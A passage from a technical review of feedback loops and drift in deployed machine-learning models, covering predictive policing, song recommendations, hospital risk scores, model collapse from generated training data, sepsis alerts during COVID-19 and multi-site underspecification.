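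That result reflects skewed records, not a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac raised the recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the enlarged records back to it on later days. The predicted gap between targeted and other places grew wider than in a run without the extra crimes. As HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out, this part of the study doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, and the loop would distort even representative records. But the 20% is an assumption. It also applies to each day's real records and doesn't compound, so a place that the algorithm targets every day should end up with about 1.2 times its original record, not with all the patrols. The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

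*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a compounding feedback loop as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When one district has even a slightly higher crime rate, such as 11% against 10%, its share of the visits tends towards 100%.

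The same thing happens in a simple calculation using averages. Suppose a city sends out 2,000 patrols a month and divides them between districts A and B in proportion to the crimes that patrols recorded in each the month before. A patrol finds a crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B.

| Month | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
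| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 952 | 115 | 95 |
| 13 | 1,517 | 483 | 167 | 48 |
| 25 | 1,816 | 184 | 200 | 18 |
| 49 | 1,980 | 20 | 218 | 2 |

The ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 10% a month, because A's higher crime rate is factored in again each month. If both districts had the same crime rate, any starting split would persist. A district that began with 90% of the records would keep 90% of the patrols, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

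How fast patrols pile up depends on how long the city keeps its records. If it uses only last month's records, A's share reaches 60% within five months and 90% in about two years. If it starts with one month of evenly split records and keeps every new one, as in the urn model, A's share takes at least six years to reach 60% and more than a billion years to reach 90%. The proof that patrols pile up is correct for both versions, but a city would notice the effect only if it used just the last month's records.

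Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled districts. The city keeps the record of each crime found in a district with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went elsewhere. In month 25, 9.2% of patrols go to B, so the city keeps about 18.4 of the 200 records from A. It keeps 90.8% of the 18.4 records from B, or about 16.7. The ratio of kept records is 1.1, the same as the true ratio of the crime rates, so the next month's split returns to 1,048 and 952.

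The correction works from any starting split as long as both districts get some patrols, but it leaves only about 35 of the 218 records. With so few, chance would typically move A's share by eight or nine percentage points. The correction also adjusts only for where the police looked. If officers record the same behaviour as a crime in one district and ignore it in the other, the correction treats this as a real difference in crime.

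Crimes reported by residents can also stop the runaway, since they enter the records regardless of where the patrols are. If residents report 44 crimes a month in A and 40 in B, and the city adds these to the patrols' records, A's share settles at 58%, still above its 52% share of the crime. But residents' reports can also be biased. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts that reported less of their crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

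Semsar and colleagues used police records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all or only aggravated assaults) and the share of crimes reported (none or 40%), and ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance.

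PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight combinations, and on average it spread patrols more evenly than hot-spot policing did. But its patrols became less even over time in all eight. Hot-spot patrols became less even in six combinations when they were based on the last month of records, but in only three when they were based on at least a year. This matches the urn calculation, in which a longer memory slows the loop.

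The direction of the loop depended on which crime records PredPol used. It moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when given records of aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when given records of all crimes. In some runs, inequality fell for a while because newly reported crime drew officers away from where they had been concentrated. Semsar and colleagues didn't extend the runs because the real pattern of crime was also changing, and in longer runs they couldn't have separated that drift from the feedback.

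Their simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols don't deter any. Deterrence would weaken the loop. In the two-district example without reports, suppose a district's crime falls in proportion to its share of patrols, halving if it gets them all. A's share of patrols then settles at 57%, because sending more patrols there leaves fewer crimes to find.

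A field trial in Los Angeles gives some evidence on deterrence and on whether the software changes who gets arrested. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed 510 days across three police divisions. Each day, officers got one of two maps, chosen at random, each marking 20 small target areas. An analyst drew one map, and an algorithm that Mohler had helped develop drew the other. At average levels of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', a difference that could be due to chance.

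The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The trial is good evidence about the immediate effect of the maps, but it provides little evidence about a slow feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated and drew on the same growing records, so any distortion would have affected both. The algorithm also used burglaries and car crimes, which victims mostly report themselves, rather than the drug offences used in the Oakland study.

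### Recommendations

The urn also describes a music service that recommends songs in proportion to their past plays. Suppose ten songs are equally good, each starts with one play, and each recommendation leads to one more. In the long run, the most played song gets 29% of all plays on average and the least played gets 1%. Chance alone determines which song gets the most plays. If each song starts with 100 plays, the most played song averages only about 11%. A service can therefore prevent much of this concentration of plays by showing new songs widely before ranking them.

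Ranking by popularity has a stronger effect. Suppose 30% of visitors click on the song at the top of a page and 10% on the one below it, whichever songs they are. The song that gets ahead early keeps the top place and eventually gets about 75% of the clicks.

A field experiment can measure the effect of position by swapping the two songs for a random group of visitors. Among 500 such visitors, the usually lower song would get about 150 clicks and the other about 50, which would show that the difference in clicks comes from position. Ordinary logs can't separate the effect of position from that of the song, because the same song was always on top. A short swap measures only the immediate response, though. If people come to like what they hear often, they will eventually prefer the song that is usually on top, and a simulation with fixed tastes will miss this change.

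The policing and music feedback loops also need different remedies. A music service may accept a slightly better song getting most of the plays, even though this reduces variety and puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A city that wants to divide patrols in proportion to crime has no such reason to accept a runaway feedback loop.

### Medical risk scores

In those examples, the model mainly changes which events people see or record. In medicine, it can also change whether the event happens. Fybish and Susnjak call this an outcome feedback loop. Adam and colleagues, and later Vaid and colleagues (2023), simulated hospitals where staff act on a risk score and prevent some of the predicted events, which changes the labels used for retraining.

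A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients a year. Without extra care, 40% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients return within a month. Staff follow up every patient with a predicted risk of at least 25%, and this follow-up halves a patient's chance of returning. In the model's first year of use, only 20% of the high-risk patients return.

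The model now looks worse because follow-up reduced returns among the patients it identified as high-risk. Before follow-up began, the high-risk group contained 400 of the 500 returning patients, a recall of 80%. Afterwards, it contains 200 of 300, or 67%. The predicted risk of 40% is also now twice the observed rate, although it was correct for patients without follow-up.

If the hospital retrains on only the latest year, the new model predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk patients, and staff stop following them up. The return rate goes back to 40%, the next model flags them again, and the hospital has 200 avoidable returns every second year. If the hospital trains on all past years instead, follow-up lasts four years before the average return rate falls below 25%, and after that it lapses one year in four.

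Recording who got follow-up lets the model estimate patients' risk without it. But if staff follow up every high-risk patient, only the old data will include high-risk patients who went without follow-up, and those data become less relevant as treatments change. Withholding follow-up from a few high-risk patients at random would supply new examples, as letting through a few suspicious payments does for a fraud model, but it would put those patients at risk.

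A self-fulfilling prediction can make a model look more accurate as it does more harm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of dying with life-saving treatment. If doctors withdraw the treatment, all 100 die, and the next model, trained on their records, predicts a 100% risk of death for similar patients. This prediction matches the records exactly, but the records don't show that about 40 of the patients would have lived with treatment.

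### Models trained on generated data

Models that generate text or images can form a feedback loop even if no one acts on their predictions, because their output can end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage, and trained the next model on the resulting text.

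The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. The later models still learned part of the task, but had higher perplexity. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original passages, performance declined only slightly.

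Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse and attribute it partly to random sampling. Suppose a fact appears once in a dataset, and each new dataset is a random sample of the same size from a model that reproduces the previous dataset's frequencies exactly. The fact has a 37% chance of being missing from the first generated dataset. If each new dataset replaces the last, a lost fact can't come back, and the chance of losing it rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Their theory assumes this full replacement, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint in the formula that states the assumption.

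In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. They then repeatedly generated an equally large set of new stories and trained a fresh model on either the new set alone or all the stories so far. The error on held-out stories rose in every generation when the new set replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated.

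Accumulation also gives each model more training data, which could explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a third option, in which the old data are replaced but the generated set grows to the size of the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly. For linear regression, exact formulas give the error in each case, which the table shows as a multiple of the first model's error.

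| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing generated set | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the last column, the data from generation i make up 1/i of the training set when they first enter it, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but rarer details such as glasses disappeared even though they were still in the training data.

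The stories also got worse faster when the models generated text at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly likely continuations and so may have removed rare text faster than ordinary sampling would. Both sets of language models were tiny by 2026 standards and nobody filtered their output, so they are now of historical interest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories that served as real data.

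Some of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

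The regression table gives another example. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. If the nine generated datasets had been real, the error would be about 0.1 instead of 1.55. Keeping all the data stops the model from getting steadily worse, but it does not prevent collapse by this definition.

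Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely in practice, because developers keep their old data and the internet doesn't disappear after each training run. They also calculate that, even with full replacement, the number of generations the simple sampling process needs to reach a single outcome is proportional to the size of the dataset, which could mean trillions of models. But they expect some rare content to be lost, and the example of the single fact shows that this can happen within a few generations. Schaeffer and one co-author also worked on the 2024 experiments that they defend.

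Later work has made the conditions more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model to data. It proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero, provided the samples are large enough and some standard assumptions hold. It also gives examples that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though maximum likelihood would work well on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that average error is the wrong measure, because a developer can realistically train only one sequence of large models and needs to know what will happen in that one.

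*Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Researchers now largely agree that models collapse when trained only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that this collapse is inevitable and that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. Researchers have not settled how much rare content survives when the training data includes some real data but less than that share. Many developers also check generated data before using it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong labeller supplies verified answers to generated questions, and each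 new model starts from the same base model. The labeller adds information from outside the loop, so success in that setting doesn't contradict the failures with unchecked text.

### When keeping old data helps

The main simulations differ in what they keep, what information enters from outside and how they assume people behave.

| Study | Data used for retraining | Information from outside the loop | Assumed response |
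|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Recent police records | The city's real records for each day | Patrols always add 20% to recorded crime |
| Ensign and colleagues, basic urn | All records | None | Finds rise in proportion to visits |
| Semsar and colleagues | A month, or a year or more | None, or reports of 40% of crimes | Patrols find crimes but don't deter them |
| Shumailov and colleagues | The newest generated text | None, or 10% of the original text | Nobody filters the text |
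| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The newest data, or everything | The original data, if kept | Nobody filters the output |

Keeping old data helps a language model because the original text is the best evidence of what the model should learn. In policing, the oldest records may be the most biased, so keeping them can slow recovery from a biased start as well as slowing runaway feedback. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 90% of the records, and the city allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime. Each month, residents report 40 crimes in each district, and patrols find 200 more in total, split between the districts in proportion to the patrols. If the city uses only the latest month's records, A's share of the patrols falls to 51% after ten months. If it keeps all records, starting with one biased month, A's share is still 72%.

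## Records of deployed models over time

Simulations show how a surge or a feedback loop could affect a model. To see what happens in practice, researchers follow models in the same place for months or years. Some study the logs of a model in use, which reflect its influence on the people who use it. Others replay old records, training a model on the early years and testing it on later ones. A replay shows how an unchanged model would have performed if nobody had acted on its predictions.

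### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

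The table shows daily figures for selected weeks. The last column gives the number of alerts expected if patients had kept triggering them at the rate seen three weeks before the first case.

| Days from first case | Patients | Alerts | Share with alerts | Alerts at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
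| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. At the old rate, the smaller number of patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day, but the model raised 1,363. The alert rate per patient had more than doubled, but total alerts rose by less because there were fewer patients.

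Wong and colleagues attribute the higher rate to cancelled elective surgery and to the remaining patients being sicker on average. The weekly figures help separate these two effects. If the missing patients had all been people who never triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953 and the rate would have risen to 14%. That roughly fits the first week after the first case, when there were fewer patients but about as many alerts as before. But from day 14 to day 35 the number of patients fell by only 5% while alerts rose by 44%, so the extra alerts must have come from sicker new patients, or from patients who scored higher than similar patients had before.

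The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, led the university committee that oversees such models. He said the alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The problem was partly staff capacity. If alerts had previously taken up 80% of the time staff had for them, a 43% increase would have raised the load ratio, ρ, from 0.8 to 1.14, even if every alert was correct.

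Singh also co-wrote an earlier letter with a different emphasis, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). It calls the Michigan alerts spurious and says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift in the narrow sense, because a feverish patient was now more likely to have COVID-19 instead. A sicker mix of patients, by contrast, could be covariate shift, with the scores as trustworthy as before.

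Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the alert counts can't show which account is right. To measure it, they would have needed to know how many patients with alerts had sepsis and how many patients with sepsis got no alert. Many alerts may have identified people in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response.

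The rise was not confined to Michigan. Larger hospitals generally saw a higher share of patients with alerts, while the smaller ones varied more.

### Two German hospitals with steadier models

A retrospective German study found milder changes over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) used about 370,000 cases from two hospitals to test models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. At hospital M, a community hospital, they trained the models on records from 2009 to 2017 and tested them on records from 2018 to 2021. At hospital H, a heart and diabetes centre, they trained on 2017 and 2018 and tested on 2019 to 2021.

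The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For sepsis, the AUROC at hospital M was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and at hospital H it rose from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021. No difference between years was statistically significant for any of the six models.

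Calibration was less stable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Predicted and actual rates drifted apart for sepsis and delirium at hospital M, mainly at higher predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis at hospital H. The kidney models stayed well calibrated. The researchers suspect that the labels caused the difference, because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values but sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, and coding habits change. Finlayson and colleagues describe a US case in which higher payments for sepsis led hospitals to record the diagnosis more often.

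Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but at hospital M the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 13.1%, 14.7% and then 17.2% in 2021. About 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both the first and last years, so even if the model caught every case, the share of stays with a false alert rose from 10.2% to 15.5%. The researchers link the rise to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. Records also grew longer at hospital H, but the sepsis alert rate there stayed close to 12.7%.

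This change barely affected the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every patient's score rises by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same but more patients cross a fixed threshold.

The study's test of clinical usefulness also gave little weight to the extra alerts. It used net benefit, which counts the correct alerts and subtracts the false ones weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the risk at which the model raises an alert. For sepsis at hospital M, p was 2.67%, so a false alert counted about 1/36 as much as a correct one. The 5.3 extra false alerts per 100 stays therefore counted as much as 0.15 missed cases. That may be reasonable if staff have time to check every alert, but the formula doesn't account for limits on their time, which were the pressing problem in Michigan.

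Annual averages could also hide a short surge. If a hospital's alert rate doubled for six weeks and then returned to normal, the rate for the whole year would rise by about 12%, assuming a constant number of patients. Hospital M's rate rose by about 12% from 2019 to 2020, but it had also risen by 11% the year before. The 2020 increase could therefore have happened without a surge, though the yearly figures can't rule one out.

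There are other reasons not to treat the German result as a direct contradiction of the American one. The researchers trained each German model on data from the hospital where they tested it. The evaluation also used everything known by the end of a patient's stay, which makes prediction easier than it is on the ward. Some of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health-software company, and they were testing their own models. In their earlier work, however, average AUROC was only 0.6 percentage points lower in live use than in a replay, so the replay method seems reasonably reliable for these models.

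### An old model beside a new one

Sepsis prediction clearly decayed in a replay over a longer period. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. Each network made its prediction four hours after admission, using only the data available by then.

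The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues illustrated this drop with an example of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, in which the model triggers an alert for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%.

| Training data | Test data | False alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
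| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Comparing early and late accuracy alone can't show whether a model did worse because it was out of date or because the later patients were harder to predict. The last row shows that a model trained on the later patients did about as well as the original had in its own time, so the main problem was that the original was out of date. That result isn't a realistic target, though, because nobody can train a model on the period that it is about to enter.

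The models that predicted death and ventilator use deteriorated less than the one that predicted sepsis, though all were for the same hospital and largely the same patients. It is therefore hard to judge a model's condition from its age without knowing what it predicts. Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods meant to find patterns that hold in every period, but these did no better overall than ordinary training on the same years. They couldn't tell how quickly the models deteriorated, because the database gives only three-year periods instead of exact dates.

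*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) makes the same comparison between old and new models for suicide risk. After eight years, the loss in AUROC relative to a freshly trained model ranged from about 5% to more than 17%, depending on the training method. A fresh model trained with the method that lost the least had an AUROC as low as 0.721, compared with 0.833 for the paper's own method, which lost 7.7% over eight years. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, so a small decline can be a poor reason to choose it.

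### The 91% figure

The best-known estimate of how often models decay comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets. Performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

They imitated deployment by picking a random date, training a model on the year before it, and testing the model on data from some time later. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and delays. Their measure was the relative error,

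E_rel = (mean squared error after the delay) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled. Doubling matters more for a model that was less accurate to begin with. All the models initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in the outcome. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error reduces the share explained to 80% for a model that started at 90%, and to 40% for one that started at 70%. The paper gives no minimum rise in error for a pair to count as degraded, so the 91% may include small changes.

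The figure is not an estimate of the share of deployed models that fail. Of the 32 datasets, 15 covered flight delays at different US airports and 11 covered the prices of different US shares, so these two subjects account for 81% of the pairs. The others covered waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers never retrained the models, even when the delay after training was as long as half the dataset's history, which probably makes decay more common than in a company that updates its models. They also left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, which probably makes decay less common.

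The "aging" that Vela and colleagues describe is concept drift in the broad sense, although they conclude that it is separate from drift because models got worse on data that looked stable. A model that nobody retrains is a fixed rule, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, which can happen even when a graph of the outcome looks steady. Their results are better evidence that the same drift hurts some models much more than others. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years.

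Model errors also followed yearly cycles for airports and clinics where the outcome itself had no visible seasonal pattern. On weather data, a neural network's errors were more strongly seasonal and had higher peaks when it was trained on three months of data than when it was trained on a full year. This supports the earlier point that training data should cover a whole seasonal cycle.

### Banks, forums and phone companies

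Recent studies outside medicine also find very different rates of decay. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied models that the bank ING uses to forecast its servers' processor and memory use. They replayed about nine months of data from eight machines. Models trained on the first weeks and never updated mostly kept a fairly constant error, but memory forecasts got gradually worse on five of the eight machines. On another machine, the error in processor forecasts rose sharply in the first weeks and then fell again without retraining, apparently because the workload had returned to its old pattern.

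ING retrains these models monthly because retraining weekly for many machines would take too much computing time. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested retraining only after a drift detector raised an alarm, which required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings. The error was lower than with monthly retraining for seven of the 16 series, the same for one and higher for eight. Most of the differences were small, but on the machine with the most frequent short changes, the error in forecasting memory use was 19% higher. After each alarm the detector stops working until it has collected new reference data, so it missed changes in the meantime.

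A model in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums decayed much faster. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. A model with no predictive power would score about 0.5, so a lower score suggests that some of the patterns it had learned had reversed, though chance can also push a single week's score below 0.5. With quarterly retraining, performance jumped after each update and stayed much steadier.

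*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The researchers tested it on successive six-month periods, each starting a month after the last, and it met its targets for only two of them. In the second, precision fell sharply while recall hardly changed. Neither shifts in the inputs nor missing values, the two routine warning signs, explained the fall. A drop in the number of customers leaving could produce this pattern without making the model worse at ranking them, just as a change in the fraud rate alters the precision of a fraud model. A change in the reasons people leave could also produce it.

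### Outages at Google

All these studies measure the quality of predictions, but a system can also fail because other parts of it break. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, the chain of programs that collects data, trains models and puts them into use. It found that most of the outages did not centre on machine learning.

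*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36 (38%) that were directly related to it. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems, in which many computers work together, at 40%. The two summaries evidently classify the failures slightly differently. Typical causes included a scheduling program that ran jobs wrongly and a step that joined data from different sources incorrectly. McGlohon also lists overload among the usual problems.

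Drift could still have caused most of the harm. The review counts only outages that somebody noticed and recorded, and a model that slowly loses accuracy may never cause one. The figures also give each outage the same weight, whether it lasted an hour or a week, and come from a single company with unusually experienced engineers.

Separating drift from system faults can also hide how they combine. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, says that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from the surrounding system, such as a stalled pipeline. If a model normally retrains every day and the pipeline stops for five days, the model in use becomes more out of date each day. Its errors rise because of drift, but an engineer has to fix the pipeline.

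The delay can last much longer than the stall. If new data normally take up 80% of the pipeline's capacity, a five-day stall leaves a backlog equal to four days of work at full capacity. New data keep arriving, so only 20% of capacity is free for the backlog, and clearing it takes 20 days. If the pipeline processes the data in order, it is still training on old data for most of that time. McGlohon recommends keeping enough spare capacity for recovery and deciding in advance which work comes first. Starting with the newest data would bring the model up to date sooner.

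Internal errors can also look like drift. Huyen writes that bugs, missing values filled in incorrectly and the use of the wrong model version cause a large percentage of the apparent data shifts on monitoring screens. A record of falling accuracy alone therefore does not show that the world has changed.

### Finding the cause of a change

A before-and-after record can show that a model's alerts or errors changed, and when. It is much weaker evidence of why they changed, because several things usually change together. At the 24 US hospitals, COVID-19 patients arrived at about the same time as elective patients disappeared, and the pandemic affected every hospital in the study, so there was no unaffected hospital for comparison.

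Splitting the record into groups can narrow the possible causes of the increase in alerts. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,634 patients had COVID-19 and half of them triggered alerts, while 12% of the others did. That would give about 1,366 alerts, almost exactly the observed number. Most of the increase would then come from patients with the new disease. If instead the alert rate had doubled among patients without COVID-19, the researchers would need to look for another cause, such as sicker patients in that group or a change in how staff recorded their condition. Doctors would still have to review patients' charts to find out which alerts were correct.

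Comparing places over the same period also helps test explanations for a change. In Germany, sepsis alerts became more common at hospital M but not at hospital H, although both went through the pandemic. The pandemic alone therefore doesn't explain the rise at hospital M, especially since the rise began before the pandemic.

Outcome feedback also distorts live records, because early treatment can make a correct sepsis alert look like a false alarm. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation based on intensive-care data, in which using one model could also make other models less accurate. Testing a model on records from before the hospital used any such model avoids this problem, but those records become less informative about current patients as they age.

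Records also tend to end when a model does badly, because its owners switch it off. A hospital can keep the record going by still calculating the scores but not showing them to staff. Finlayson and colleagues recommend such silent running before a hospital first uses a model in a new setting, and it would work equally well during a pause. Staff can't act on scores they don't see, so the hospital could use later diagnoses to check whether the hidden alerts were right.

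## Studies of one model at many sites

A long record from one hospital can show that a model keeps working there without showing why. The model may rely on signs of disease, or on local practices such as which patients get a second blood test, and both give correct predictions as long as the practices last. Another hospital has different practices, equipment and patients, so using the model there helps to show what it relies on. Growth within one place is a weaker test because conditions change less. For example, a robotaxi company that adds cars in a city it already serves still drives mostly on the same streets.

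### Equal scores from different cues

Suppose staff at a hospital repeat a blood test for every patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else. Sepsis develops in 32% of patients with low blood pressure and 2% of the others. A model predicts each patient's risk as

2% + a·(low blood pressure) + b·(repeated test)

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. At this hospital the two inputs are always equal, so every pair of weights that adds up to 30 percentage points gives the same, correct predictions. No test on this hospital's patients can tell the pairs apart.

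Two other hospitals have the same pattern of disease, but hospital B repeats the test for every patient and hospital C never repeats it. The table shows the predicted risk for patients with normal and low blood pressure.

| Weights a and b | Training hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 2%, 32% | 2%, 32% | 2%, 32% |
| 15 and 15 | 2%, 32% | 17%, 32% | 2%, 17% |
| 0 and 30 | 2%, 32% | 32%, 32% | 2%, 2% |

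If the model raises an alert above 10%, the last version flags every patient at hospital B and none at hospital C.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. They distinguish this from cases where a cue specific to that setting carries extra information. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the pictures don't show, so the most accurate model for those pictures has to use the ink. But the marks will be missing when the model is used to help with diagnosis. In the blood-test example, the developers could drop the cue without losing accuracy in the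 training setting.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model for acute kidney injury on US Department of Veterans Affairs records covering 703,782 patients, using three types of network with five random seeds each. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers then edited the test records, moving each patient's history to a different time of day and removing blood tests that doctors don't need for this diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or moments than those that flipped in the other. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

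Editing records keeps everything else the same, but it does not reproduce the data of a real second hospital, and no two hospitals differ by a uniform shift of the clock. A more natural test used ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again identical except for their random starting values. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them were similarly calibrated for the four familiar types of camera but not for the unfamiliar one.

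The ordinary test score also did not reliably predict which version would cope best. Among 50 versions of a general image classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and there was little relation between the two scores. A good result at a new site is therefore evidence only about the trained model that was tested, and developers need to check again if they retrain it, even on the same data.

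### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its development sites

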